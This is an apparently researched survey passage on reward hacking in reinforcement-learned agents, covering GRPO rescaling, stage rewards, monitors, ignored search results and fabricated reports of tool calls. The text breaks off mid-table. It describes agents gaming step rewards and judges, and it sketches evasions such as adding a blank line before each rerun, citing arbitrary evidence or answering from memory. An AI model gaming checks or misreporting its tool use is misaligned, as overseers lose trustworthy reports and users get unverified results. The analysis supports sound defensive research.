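No known training run has measured how often web agents learn to fill in forms superficially. Verma (2026) gives the clearest description of the behavior in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning. Verma writes that agents rewarded separately for each web step keep filling in fields and never submit the form. It is unclear whether this describes an actual run, and Verma does not say how often it happens.

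The film-trailer agent described earlier did something similar with media tools. Zhao and colleagues report that when step scores had a constant weight, the agent kept gathering evidence late in training but often stopped before committing to a final result.

Verma recommends rewarding the agent for filling in a form field only when a program confirms that the value is correct, and withholding efficiency bonuses until the agent has made verified progress. Withholding every reward until the task succeeds would leave an agent that always fails at first with nothing to learn from.

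*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train web agents on synthetic websites. A program reads the site's database and checks conditions such as whether a form meets the task's requirements. The agent's reward is the change in the weighted share of conditions met. If a condition specifies Friday, selecting Saturday would earn nothing for the date.

By contrast, *TGPO* (2025) gives a web agent a point when a vision-language model confirms that an action changed the page as expected. It also penalizes repeated actions, which should discourage an agent from refilling the same field. But selecting Saturday changes the page as expected, so a wrong date could still earn the point. *OpenWebRL* (2026) doesn't score individual steps for progress. It has a judge assess the whole run, so the agent can't collect points for each field, though the judge could still overlook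 the wrong date.

Programs that check saved records can have gaps too. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) deliberately filled in one field that the task hadn't asked for. WorkArena's form check, which ran once after submission, passed all 36 attempts.

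## Rerunning commands to satisfy a workflow check

When a task has a known end state, such as a restaurant booking for four on Friday, a program can check the saved record. Developers who train agents to repair software may also want to reward good working habits, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, which are harder to check. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for each stage of a plan it completes and use a judge for conditions a program can't check. An agent could pass a stage by rerunning a test command until it seemed to have tried several repairs, so the researchers penalize such repetition and limit the reward for each stage. An agent trained without the penalty repeated commands much more often. The limit is less effective than it appears because GRPO rescales the rewards when every attempt at a task fails.

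### From a plan to a stage reward

The agents repair bugs in code repositories and carry out other tasks through a command line. Before acting, each agent explores the files and adapts a general list of stages into a plan for the task. For a bug, the stages are exploring the repository, reproducing the problem, fixing it, verifying the fix and creating a patch, a file of code changes.

A larger model translates the plan into Lean, a language in which a computer can check logical statements. Each stage gets conditions that must hold when the agent enters it and others that must hold when the agent leaves. After the attempt, a model assigns every step to a stage. It uses only the step and its neighbors to determine whether the agent stayed in the current stage, moved to the next or returned to an earlier one.

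A stage earns a reward of +1 if its required exit conditions hold and −1 otherwise. Programs in Lean or Python check the conditions that code can test directly, such as whether the agent ran a command that matches a given pattern. A judge checks the conditions that need interpretation, such as whether a change addresses the cause of the bug. The judge must cite evidence from the agent's actions and their results, so the agent's claim that tests passed doesn't count as evidence that they ran. Lean then combines the results from the programs and the judge to determine the reward.

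Lean ensures only that the answers combine correctly. Models still translate the plan, divide the attempt into stages and answer the judged conditions, and they can make mistakes in any of these steps. The researchers had another model review 5,912 stage rewards from training, and it disagreed with 4.84% of them, or about 286. They don't say how many of the disputed rewards were too high.

In one of their published examples, an agent received credit for a faulty stage, though it wasn't gaming the reward. The task was to write text-replacement rules that turn a chess position into every legal next position. A partly trained agent built a filter to remove moves that leave the king in check, but it miscounted the distances for knight and pawn attacks. The judge passed this stage because the filter gave the right answer on a sample position, which didn't test those attacks. The filter then caused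 the attempt to fail two of its final tests.

### Reruns that look like repairs

A plan may require the agent to keep fixing and retesting its code. Wang, Friedland and colleagues warn that an agent could mislead the judge into passing such a stage by running the same test command several times, though they don't report observing this. Similarly, the restaurant agent could press "Reserve" five times for the same full evening and get credit for trying other times.

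Their main defence is a separate reward for each step's tool calls, which is either 0 or −1. Programs assign it, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by explaining itself well. They penalize an agent for:

- running the same command for the third time in a row
- running commands that do nothing, such as a fixed delay
- using the command line only to print fixed text
- running a script that only prints fixed text
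- taking no action in a step, unless it is the last one
- running a command again within a stage without changing anything in the environment

Because this reward is never positive, an agent can't collect points by making more tool calls. The slide-making agent could, since every successful call earned it 0.01. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam concluded from that failure that tools that only report on the state of the work should carry a penalty or earn less with each use.

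An agent could probably avoid the rules on repetition by adding a blank line to a file before each rerun, because the file would have changed. The sequence would also look even more like a series of repairs. The rules can also penalize sensible behavior, such as waiting 30 seconds for a server to start.

### What each step can earn

Let α be the outcome reward, which is 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one. Let β be the stage reward, also 1 or −1. Before any penalty, each step in the stage earns

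- α + 0.5β, if the attempt succeeds
- α + 0.2β, if the attempt fails

If the step breaks one of the rules above, it earns this score or −1, whichever is lower. That gives the following rewards:

| Attempt and stage | Ordinary step | Penalized step |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempt, stage passed | 1.5 | −1 |
| Successful attempt, stage failed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed attempt, stage passed | −0.8 | −1 |
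| Failed attempt, stage failed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Stage credit can't make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one. A step in a failed attempt earns at most −0.8, while an ordinary step in a successful attempt earns at least 0.5, even if the agent failed the stage.

Training doesn't add these rewards up over an attempt, whereas it did for the phone agent that prolonged its tasks. It credits each step only with that step's own reward, and the training objective averages over the steps in a stage. Rerunning a command therefore benefits the agent only if it changes the verdict on the stage. The agent also has little reason to plan stages that are easy to pass, because the text of the plan receives only the outcome reward.

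The bottom half of the table shows a weakness in the penalty. The penalty has no effect in a failed stage of a failed attempt, because the reward there is already below −1. If the reruns lead the judge to pass the stage, the reward rises from −1.2 to −1 even for the penalized steps, and to −0.8 for the ordinary steps in that stage.

The researchers use these stage rewards only for tasks where none of the attempts succeed or at least 75% do, because outcome rewards provide a less stable signal there. For all other tasks, every step gets the outcome reward alone. In the main training runs, with 32 attempts per task, the stage rewards are therefore off when between 1 and 23 attempts succeed. The penalty is off too, so if 16 attempts succeed, a pointless rerun in one of them gets the same reward as the repair.

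### When every attempt fails

This version of GRPO calculates a step's advantage using a group of all steps in the same stage across all attempts at a task.

Suppose every attempt fails, and a fraction q of the steps belong to attempts that passed the stage. Write c for the weight on the stage reward, which is 0.2 here. Without penalties, the steps earn either −1 + c or −1 − c, so

- average = −1 + c(2q − 1)
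- standard deviation = 2c√(q(1 − q))
- advantage if the stage passed = √((1 − q)/q)
- advantage if the stage failed = −√(q/(1 − q))

The small gap between −0.8 and −1.2 has become the whole training signal, and the weight c has cancelled out, so reducing it from 0.2 to 0.02 would change nothing. If a quarter of the steps come from passed stages, their advantage is about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6, the same numbers that one real success in four attempts would produce.

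The penalty may not prevent this. Imagine that all 32 attempts fail and that the agent spends four steps of each one verifying its fix. In eight of them, two of the four steps are reruns that break the rules but fool the judge into passing the stage. The other 24 attempts fail it. The average reward is −1.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, which gives these advantages:

| Step | Reward | Advantage |
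|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step, stage passed | −0.8 | +2.3 |
| Penalized rerun, stage passed | −1 | +0.9 |
| Step in a failed stage | −1.2 | −0.5 |

Training would make the penalized reruns more common only if the judge is fooled and most other attempts fail the stage. If most attempts passed it honestly, the average would rise above −1 and training would discourage the reruns. Training would also strongly discourage them on tasks the agent usually solves, where a rerun earns −1 and an ordinary step in a successful attempt earns at least 0.5. That may be enough to also prevent the habit on harder tasks.

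Groups in which every attempt fails aren't rare on hard tasks. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails all 32 attempts about 19% of the time, and one with a 1% chance does so about 72% of the time. Wang, Friedland and colleagues don't report how many of their training groups contained only failures.

### Collapse under a tiny step reward

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this rescaling can do. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, the household text game, and gave it 10 points for completing a task. At each step, the agent also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction. The step reward was 0.1 times the change in this score. Over a whole attempt, these rewards could add or subtract at most 0.1.

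The agent drifted towards familiar situations that it could easily predict. Its predictions became perfect, but by update 85 its success rate had fallen to zero, and it used all 50 steps of each attempt. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

Making the step reward weaker didn't help. Training also collapsed when the weight was 0.03 or 0.01, as the algebra predicts. These are the average success rates over the last six tests in each run:

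| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Standard GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
| The same, but ignoring groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

The division caused the collapse, and the prediction reward didn't improve success even when it did no harm. The reward was loop-neutral, meaning that its gains and losses over a loop summed to zero, but this didn't protect the agent because GRPO rescaled each step's reward separately instead of rescaling the sum.

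Stage rewards may be safer than prediction rewards. An agent can make perfect predictions without doing any of its task, but it usually has to do some real work to pass a stage. How easily the agent can exploit the reward seems to matter. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that the agent couldn't influence and that varied by the same amount. Success fell to 23.4% but not to zero.

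*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) reports the same problem with school mathematics. A right answer earned 1 point, and the model lost up to 0.3 points for length, so when every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest scored best. Within 40 updates, accuracy fell from about 71.5% to 8.0%, and the answers shrank to a few words or fewer. Accuracy reached 75.4% when training ignored groups where all the answers were right or all were wrong. In a single run without division by the standard deviation, accuracy ended at 71.8%.

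Other shortcuts did less damage. When Yu gave the best scores to the longest wrong answers, or to wrong answers in the expected format, accuracy stayed above 73%. These were single short runs, but they support Yu's suggestion that a shortcut does the most harm when it destroys the answer. Rerunning commands is more like writing a long answer, because it mainly wastes steps and the agent can still go on to fix the bug.

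Wang, Friedland and colleagues could make their limit more effective by not dividing by the standard deviation. If a quarter of the steps were in passed stages, the advantage for passing would be 0.3 when every attempt fails, while a real success in one attempt out of four would get 1.5. Ignoring groups with only failures would also work, but the agent would learn nothing from the tasks it never solves, which are a large part of the reason for stage rewards.

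*LexiHorizon* (2026) makes that trade-off with a search agent. Each tool call adds a bonus of 0.5% of the reward for the answer, up to 15% after 30 calls. A fully correct answer earns 0.9, so its bonus is at most 0.135, and a wrong answer gains nothing however often the agent searches. When all the attempts are correct, though, the number of calls may be the main difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify that difference.

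### What happened without the penalty

Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained two models with the full method, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. They tested them on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 bugs and other issues from Python projects, and on two versions of TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Model | SWE-Bench-Verified | TerminalBench-2.0 | TerminalBench-2.1 |
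|---|---|---|---|
| 9B before training | 44.0 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| 9B after training | 64.2 | 32.8 | 29.5 |
| 27B before training | 83.0 | 64.7 | 69.6 |
| 27B after training | 84.2 | 68.2 | 77.3 |

Neither model collapsed with the rescaling. The researchers also trained the smaller model on software tasks for 30 updates with different rewards to see what the step-level rewards contributed. With outcome rewards alone, its success rate rose for 15 updates, then fell back to near its starting level by update 20. The success rate reached 56.0% with the full method and 49.4% without the penalty for empty tool calls.

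In the run without the penalty, the agent made 66.8% more repeated commands than it had before training. With the penalty, such commands almost disappeared. The agent trained without the penalty also made 18.7% more tool calls in total than the one trained with it. According to the researchers, the agent without the penalty learned to satisfy the judge by printing fixed text and repeating commands that only read files or served as placeholders. They don't say whether it also reran tests to imitate a series of repairs, as in their example.

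This is good evidence that the agent gamed the stage rewards during training, but it comes from a single run. The researchers counted repetitions with the same rules they used to penalize them, so an agent that added a blank line before each rerun would appear to have stopped repeating itself. They also don't report how often repeated commands led to a stage being wrongly marked as passed. The agent's success rate still ended above its initial 44.0%, so the run doesn't meet the stricter definition of reward hacking.

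The experiment had no run without the limit on stage rewards, and none with stage rewards on every task. It therefore supports the penalty but doesn't show whether the other two defences helped.

### More attempts instead of stage rewards

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that developers can often do without step rewards if they make more attempts at each task. Outcome rewards need a mix of successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both is

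1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a task with a 5% success rate, this is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32.

The CANOPY training method rewards only the outcome. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average success rate from 32.4% to 83.2%. The run submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9% on the standard tasks and 67.6% on a harder set that includes unfamiliar apps. Within about 10 updates, there were no more groups in which every attempt failed.

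Success was 16.4 points lower with 8 attempts per task instead of 32, although that model also trained on only a quarter as many attempts overall. Success was 1.8 points lower with partial credit at the end for the share of checks passed. Each comparison used one training run, so the smaller difference could be chance.

CANOPY also raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter model on SWE-Bench-Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%, a gain of 16.6 points. Wang, Friedland and colleagues gained 20.2 points with the same base model. We can't infer much from this difference about which reward is better, because the two teams used different software to connect the model to the repositories. Pu and colleagues also turned off the model's reasoning mode and gave it much less room for text.

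Their results suggest that outcome-only training can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the reward. Splitting each batch of attempts across two updates lowered success on AppWorld by 17.4 points, and removing the penalty for drifting from the original model lowered it by 7.0 points. The outcome-only run in *Lean4AgenticRL* that deteriorated after 15 updates might have done better with different settings.

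CANOPY's software experiment also based its reward on more than success. An attempt that crashed or produced no usable patch earned −0.2, while one with a wrong patch earned 0. When every attempt fails, GRPO turns this small difference into a full-size training signal too. The agent then learns to submit a patch whether or not it fixes the bug. That may be useful early in training, and Pu and colleagues report no harm from it.

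Making more attempts takes a lot of compute. The AppWorld run required 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 hours of GPU time. This approach also needs a program to check whether each attempt succeeded, so the results may not carry over to live websites.

### Penalties from a second model

Fixed rules catch only the tricks that their designers thought of. Developers can also use a second model as a monitor, which looks for gaming more generally, and reduce the reward when it finds some. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model that answered in a single response, without using tools over many steps. In the main task, the model wrote code and could cheat by replacing the function that tested the code.

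Most runs still learned to cheat when training used a simple version of either of two monitors: a language model acting as a judge, or a small classifier that read the trained model's internal activity. A policy can learn to avoid a monitor's penalties by making its gaming harder to detect.

The monitor has to make gaming earn less reward than honest work. The researchers simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random. They estimate that against this monitor, cheating would earn an average of 0.8 points and trying to solve the problem about 1.25. Honest work also earns more when the tasks are easier. Without any monitor, every run learned to cheat on the hardest set of problems, but only 60% did on the easiest.

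The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. They used easier problems and a stronger judge, and made the judge flag more responses, which also produced more false alarms. In a medical chat task, the model agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses 23.2 points less often than when trained without a monitor. When the model wrote short biographies, the rate of responses padded with invented facts fell by 86.2 points, whereas a simpler judge hadn't reduced it at all.

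A monitor like this might detect an agent that adds a blank line before each rerun, which fixed rules would probably miss. But if the developers used GRPO, it would rescale the monitor's penalties too. When every attempt at a task fails, a false alarm could be the only difference between two attempts' rewards, and training would strongly discourage the flagged attempt even if the penalty was small.

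## Tool calls whose results are not used

An agent can run a new, sensible search at every step and still ignore the results. Rules against repeated commands don't catch this, because the calls themselves look normal. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and studies it in research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and other sources over several steps. An agent trained in the usual way came to rely almost entirely on one tool, and it claimed to have found information when its search results contained none. The researchers then trained an agent that had to cite its evidence, and rewarded it for reacting when that evidence changed. The new agent answered more questions correctly, but the paper only gives an example of ignored results and doesn't count them, so we can't tell how much of the problem the method removed.

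### What the original agents earned

The original agents had no step reward model. Their reward was

R = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer

where "format" measures whether the tool calls and other output follow the required syntax, "answer" measures whether the final answer is correct, and λ sets the balance. So this isn't a case of an agent gaming a learned step score. It matters here because a step reward that gives credit for well-formed or relevant-looking searches would encourage the same behavior.

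Ma, Huang and colleagues define tool-call hacking as an agent earning high rewards for format and answers while its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. The two signs they give are that the agent's calls narrow to one tool or a fixed pattern, and that its reasoning or answers stay the same when someone changes the meaning of the search results.

In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute such behavior to rewarding only the outcome, but adding rewards for tool use can make it worse. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that answers questions about images often skipped its tools when training rewarded only accuracy. When training also rewarded tool use, the agent called its tools more but often wrote its answer before calling them.

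A reward for progress can have a similar effect. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, trained search agents with IGPO, a method that rewards each step for moving closer to the correct answer. Such a reward gives a lucky guess the same credit as a fact the agent has just read. They had GPT-5.5 judge whether each attempt relied mainly on the retrieved evidence or on the agent's prior beliefs. The share that relied on prior beliefs rose during training, even among attempts that ended in the right answer.

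### Measuring the collapse onto one tool

Ma, Huang and colleagues measure the diversity of an agent's tool use by its normalised entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) ÷ log K

where p₁ is the share of calls that go to the first tool, and so on, and K is the number of tools available. H is 0 if every call goes to the same tool and 1 if the agent uses all of them equally. An agent with three tools that makes eight calls to one and one call to each of the others has an entropy of 0.58.

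This number fell during training for DeepResearcher, an earlier agent trained on format and answer rewards. For the agent trained with Proof-of-Use, it varied widely at first and then settled at an intermediate level.

They also retrained DeepResearcher with an extra tool, a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), and called the result DeepResearcher+. Then they counted tool calls on 1,000 test questions. The entropies in the last column can be calculated from the shares.

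| Agent | Web search | Knowledge graph | Web browser | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher | 88.4% | not available | 11.6% | 0.52 |
| DeepResearcher+ | 94.6% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 0.22 |
| Proof-of-Use | 51.8% | 27.5% | 20.7% | 0.93 |

DeepResearcher+ almost never used the browser to open the pages it had found, so it usually saw only the titles, addresses and short extracts that the search tool returns.

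Some of the drop in entropy from 0.52 to 0.22 comes from the formula, which divides by log 3 instead of log 2 once the knowledge graph is added. If DeepResearcher had kept using its other tools in the same proportions and never called the knowledge graph, its entropy would still have fallen to 0.33.

Low entropy doesn't prove gaming either, because web search may be the best tool for most of these questions. On two sets of biomedical questions, DeepResearcher+ scored 37.1 and 42.4, compared with 38.9 and 42.1 for the original, so the narrower tool use did little or no harm to its scores. Ma, Huang and colleagues suggest that whichever tool earns rewards early in training gets reinforced, and the agent uses the others less and less before it learns what they are good for. An agent can fail to explore in this way even if it reads every result carefully. An agent that picked its tools at random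 would have an entropy close to 1 even if it ignored everything they returned.

Counting distinct search queries has the same weakness. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of unique queries fell during training under two other methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, and interprets this as a sign that searching became more repetitive or shallow. But an agent may also search less because it searches better. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that, on questions that some agents got right and others got wrong, the successful agents made 14 fewer searches on average.

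### Replacing the results with one word

The second sign is better evidence because it comes from a direct test of whether the results matter. Ma, Huang and colleagues replaced the text of search results with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. Their Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and said it would try another tool. The researchers say this contrast was consistent across questions, but they don't give a rate. Their agent also had an advantage because its format required it to say whether each result was useful.

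Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, put numbers on a similar test. They studied two agents that write code to crop, enlarge or measure parts of an image. They took finished attempts, kept the tool calls, blanked out the results, and had the agent answer again. These are the scores of one of the agents, DeepEyesV2:

| Test | With results | With blank results |
|---|---|---|
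| V* Bench (small details in photographs) | 82.2 | 83.8 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 52.2 | 48.0 |

The tool results helped somewhat in mathematics and hardly at all on the other two tests. In one attempt, the agent was supposed to identify a glove's material, but its code only reloaded the original picture. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solvable without them, either by the same agent with its tools forbidden or by a similar model that had never learned to use tools. For the other agent, Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

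### Numbered evidence and the citation reward

Proof-of-Use gives each item that a tool returns its own number. After each tool call, the agent must begin its reasoning by stating whether the results were useful and, if so, which items it relied on. A program can use these statements to check each step.

A step earns a citation reward of +1 if its statement follows the required syntax, includes a citation if and only if the verdict is "useful", and cites only numbers that belong to items the tool returned. Otherwise, the step earns −1.

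Suppose a user asks in what year a certain restaurant opened. The search returns three items: (1) an interview in which the owner gives the year, (2) a page about a restaurant of the same name in another city, and (3) a recipe for soup. The agent could respond in these ways:

| Verdict and citation | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| Useful, cites the interview | +1 |
| Useful, cites the recipe | +1 |
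| Not useful, cites nothing | +1 |
| Useful, cites nothing | −1 |
| Useful, cites an item 9 that doesn't exist | −1 |

An agent can therefore earn the full citation reward by always citing the first item, whatever it contains. It can also declare everything useless and answer from memory.

The citation reward for an attempt is the average over all steps after the first, so the agent can't earn more by searching for longer. But an agent that answers immediately gets 0, while one that makes a single pointless search and cites any item gets 1. On its own, the citation reward would therefore encourage the pointless searches that the method is meant to prevent.

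### Altering the cited evidence

The next reward tests whether the agent's verdict depends on what the cited items say. Let q be the probability that the agent assigns to "useful" after reading the original results. A language model then degrades the cited evidence, and q′ is the new probability. After a verdict of "useful", the agent earns

q − q′

For a verdict of "not useful", the formula reverses the sign.

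If the agent cites the interview and the altered version no longer gives the year, q might fall from 0.9 to 0.2, which earns the agent 0.7. An agent that cites whatever comes first would be about equally confident before and after, say 0.90 and 0.88, and earn 0.02. Both agents get the same citation reward, but now the first one scores much higher.

An agent could still game this test, which measures its verdict on the evidence but not the reasoning or answer that follows. It might learn to judge accurately whether a page is useful and then answer from memory anyway. If the degraded text is recognisably garbled, the agent could also learn to approve any fluent text and reject any garbled text, which would earn it a high reward for citing the soup recipe. Nobody has reported either strategy, but the rewards described so far wouldn't prevent them.

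A third reward therefore depends on whether the final answer agrees with the items the agent cited, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. A recipe can't support an opening date, so the agent that cites one should fail this check even if it knows the right year.

### Shifting towards correct answers

Because a weak agent seldom answers correctly, Proof-of-Use initially gives more weight to whether the answer agrees with its sources, then gradually shifts that weight to whether the answer is correct. Early in training, an agent can therefore earn some reward for finding a relevant page and reporting it accurately, even if its answer is wrong.

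Ma, Huang and colleagues describe this as a transition from process rewards to outcome rewards, but only the part of the reward that concerns the answer changes. The citation and altered-evidence rewards keep the same weights throughout. The transition was more complete for the film-trailer agent described earlier, because its judge's step scores lost all their weight partway through training.

Keeping citation rewards until the end of training gives the agent more time to find ways to earn them with little effort. But if those rewards ended earlier, late training would reward only correct answers, and the agent could go back to ignoring its search results, as DeepResearcher did.

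### Results on seven sets of questions

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to imitate example attempts that followed the citation rules and took 3 to 10 steps. They then trained it with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, using eight attempts per question.

They tested it on 3,197 questions from those two sets and five others. They compared it with two systems that retrieve documents without reinforcement learning and with several search agents, including Search-o1, Search-R1, R1-Searcher, Chain-of-Agents and DeepResearcher. The table compares Proof-of-Use with DeepResearcher, generally the strongest of these. F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, and the judge's score is a language model's grade of the answer.

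| Questions | DeepResearcher, F1 | Proof-of-Use, F1 | DeepResearcher, judge | Proof-of-Use, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 52.8 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 59.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| Natural Questions | 39.6 | 45.5 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 78.4 | 77.6 | 85.0 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 71.0 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 48.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 61.2 |

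Proof-of-Use had the highest judge score on all seven test sets, but the highest F1 on only four. On average, it beat DeepResearcher by 5.2 points in judge score and 3.0 points in F1. The only external judge the paper names is GPT-4o-mini, which also scored the agent's answers in training. If the same model graded the tests, the agent may have learned to write answers that this model scores highly, and the F1 scores would be more reliable.

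The agent also did well with a tool it had never seen in training, a search engine for biomedical papers. It scored 45.6 and 48.7 on the two biomedical sets, about 6 to 7 points more than DeepResearcher.

These comparisons don't isolate the new rewards. The Proof-of-Use agent also had a knowledge graph, which DeepResearcher lacked, and it learned from examples of careful citation before reinforcement learning began. The ablations come closer, but they are incomplete:

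- **Altered evidence.** Doubling the budget for altered-evidence tests from one to two made training more stable and raised the final score. The researchers kept the smaller budget because each extra test makes training considerably more expensive. They also trained a version without this reward, but rest their case mainly on the comparison between the two budgets.
- **Agreement between answer and sources.** Without this reward, training became unstable and then collapsed late in the run. The paper doesn't describe what the collapsed agent did, so it could have been gaming the remaining rewards or simply failing to learn.
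- **Citations.** No run leaves out the citation reward, so its contribution is unknown. The gradual shift in weights has no separate test either.

### Reacting to evidence and weighing it

An agent rewarded for reacting to evidence may learn to react to everything. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested such a reward alone. Their method, CIPO, takes the agent's next piece of reasoning and search query, and calculates how likely the model was to write it with and without access to the latest search results. The reward is

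(1/m) × [log P(next step, results visible) − log P(next step, results hidden)]

where m is the number of tokens in the step. If the agent would have written the same thing anyway, the reward is about zero.

Unlike the altered-evidence test in Proof-of-Use, this measures the effect on the agent's reasoning instead of on a verdict. But it also favors quoting irrelevant text, since the words of a soup recipe are hard to predict without seeing the recipe. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter agent. The middle columns give the share of attempts that used evidence supporting the right answer and the share that used irrelevant evidence:

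| Training reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Reaction to results only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

With only the reaction reward, the agent used supporting evidence more than twice as often, but its use of irrelevant evidence rose by an even larger factor. Adding the outcome reward corrected this, presumably because irrelevant evidence seldom leads to right answers. But the outcome reward can't always correct the problem. When a smaller agent received both rewards, with the reaction reward calculated only from unhelpful passages, its use of irrelevant evidence reached 45.3%.

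Search results can also be relevant but false. *EchoSpec* (2026) added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the documents that search agents could find and left the original evidence in place. The copies overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers. An agent misled in this way would still pass a test of whether its answers depend on evidence.

*EchoSpec* therefore specifies what the agent should do after each kind of change. If someone rewrites the original evidence, the answer should change with it. If someone deletes it, the agent should decline to answer. If someone only adds copies of a claim, whether true or false, the answer should stay the same. A reward based on these rules would be harder to earn by reacting to every change in the same way, but designers can only use it where they control the documents and know which is the original source.

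### Answers the model already knew

Suppose the agent correctly recalls that the restaurant opened in 1998. It searches for "restaurant opened 1998", finds the interview, cites it and answers, which earns the citation reward. It also passes the altered-evidence test, because it no longer labels the interview useful if someone removes the year. The answer is correct and agrees with the source, but the agent would have given the same answer without searching.

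This agent fits the definition of tool-call hacking only loosely, and its behavior may be what the user wants, because checking a memory is a good reason to search. But it could learn to look for support for what it remembers instead of for the answer. If it misremembers the year as 1989, it may search for that year, find a blog post with the same error, and pass the first three tests. It would then lose only the reward for correct answers.

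Models can answer many questions in common benchmarks without search results. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without search on 3,869 questions meant for search agents. A DeepSeek model's answer exactly matched the reference answer on 36.65% of the questions, and Qwen3-32B's did on 18.58%. When a model can answer a question without searching, an outcome reward can't distinguish an agent that reads its results from one that doesn't.

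Harder questions reduce the problem. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* looked at 366 questions that required long searches and where only some agents found the key evidence. Agents that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Training on questions like these would give an agent little reward for ignoring its search results, but a weak agent might hardly ever succeed on them.

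### Tools that act instead of retrieving

Proof-of-Use covers only tools that retrieve information. Ma, Huang and colleagues leave out code and mathematics tools, arguing that it is easier to see when those tools fail and whether their results matter. They don't discuss tools that change something in the world, such as those that book a table or issue a refund. An agent can get the right result with such a tool without having had grounds for the action.

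*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 656 tasks. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge. It may pick the right charge and amount without first checking that the charge is a duplicate. A program records what the agent's tool calls have established about each item. Reading an amount of $49.99 on one charge doesn't count as evidence about another charge with the same amount.

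When the models only had to judge whether a proposed action was justified, Claude Opus 5 was right 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.5%. When they had to investigate and then carry out a single action, using each company's own agent software, their success rates fell to 60.3% and 52.7%. Many failures came from acting before the evidence was complete. Once an agent had the evidence, it usually carried out a single action correctly. These errors occurred in testing, and nothing indicates that training rewarded them.

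A ledger like this could serve as a step reward for actions, since it doesn't rely on a judge or on the agent's own account. A refund issued before the necessary checks would earn no credit. But an agent could earn the credit by opening every required record and then issuing the refund it had already decided on. The ledger records which facts the tools returned before the action, and as Lin and colleagues point out, that doesn't establish what the model relied on.

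## Steps that are described but never carried out

Agents sometimes report the results of tool calls that never ran. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found such reports in 0.0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was the software around the model, which accepted an answer before running the call that the answer described. The study didn't train these agents against step rewards, so the rates aren't evidence of gaming. But they show how often some models already report steps that a scorer would wrongly reward if it read only the agent's account.

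### Counting reports of calls that never ran

Gurram tested 13 models, mainly on tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, to measure how much damage one wrong tool-call argument does. Gurram set the harness (the software that passes text between the model and its tools) to intercept the first tool call and change one argument to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Ten models had 200 runs each and three had 50 each. The percentages are shares of all these runs, whether the final answer was right or wrong.

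A run counts as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its final answer still asserts an action or result that depends on a tool. Empty answers, placeholders, refusals and statements of what the agent intends to do don't count. A program applied this rule, and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, also judged the runs without a tool call. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by the rule | Fabricated, by the judge |
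|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
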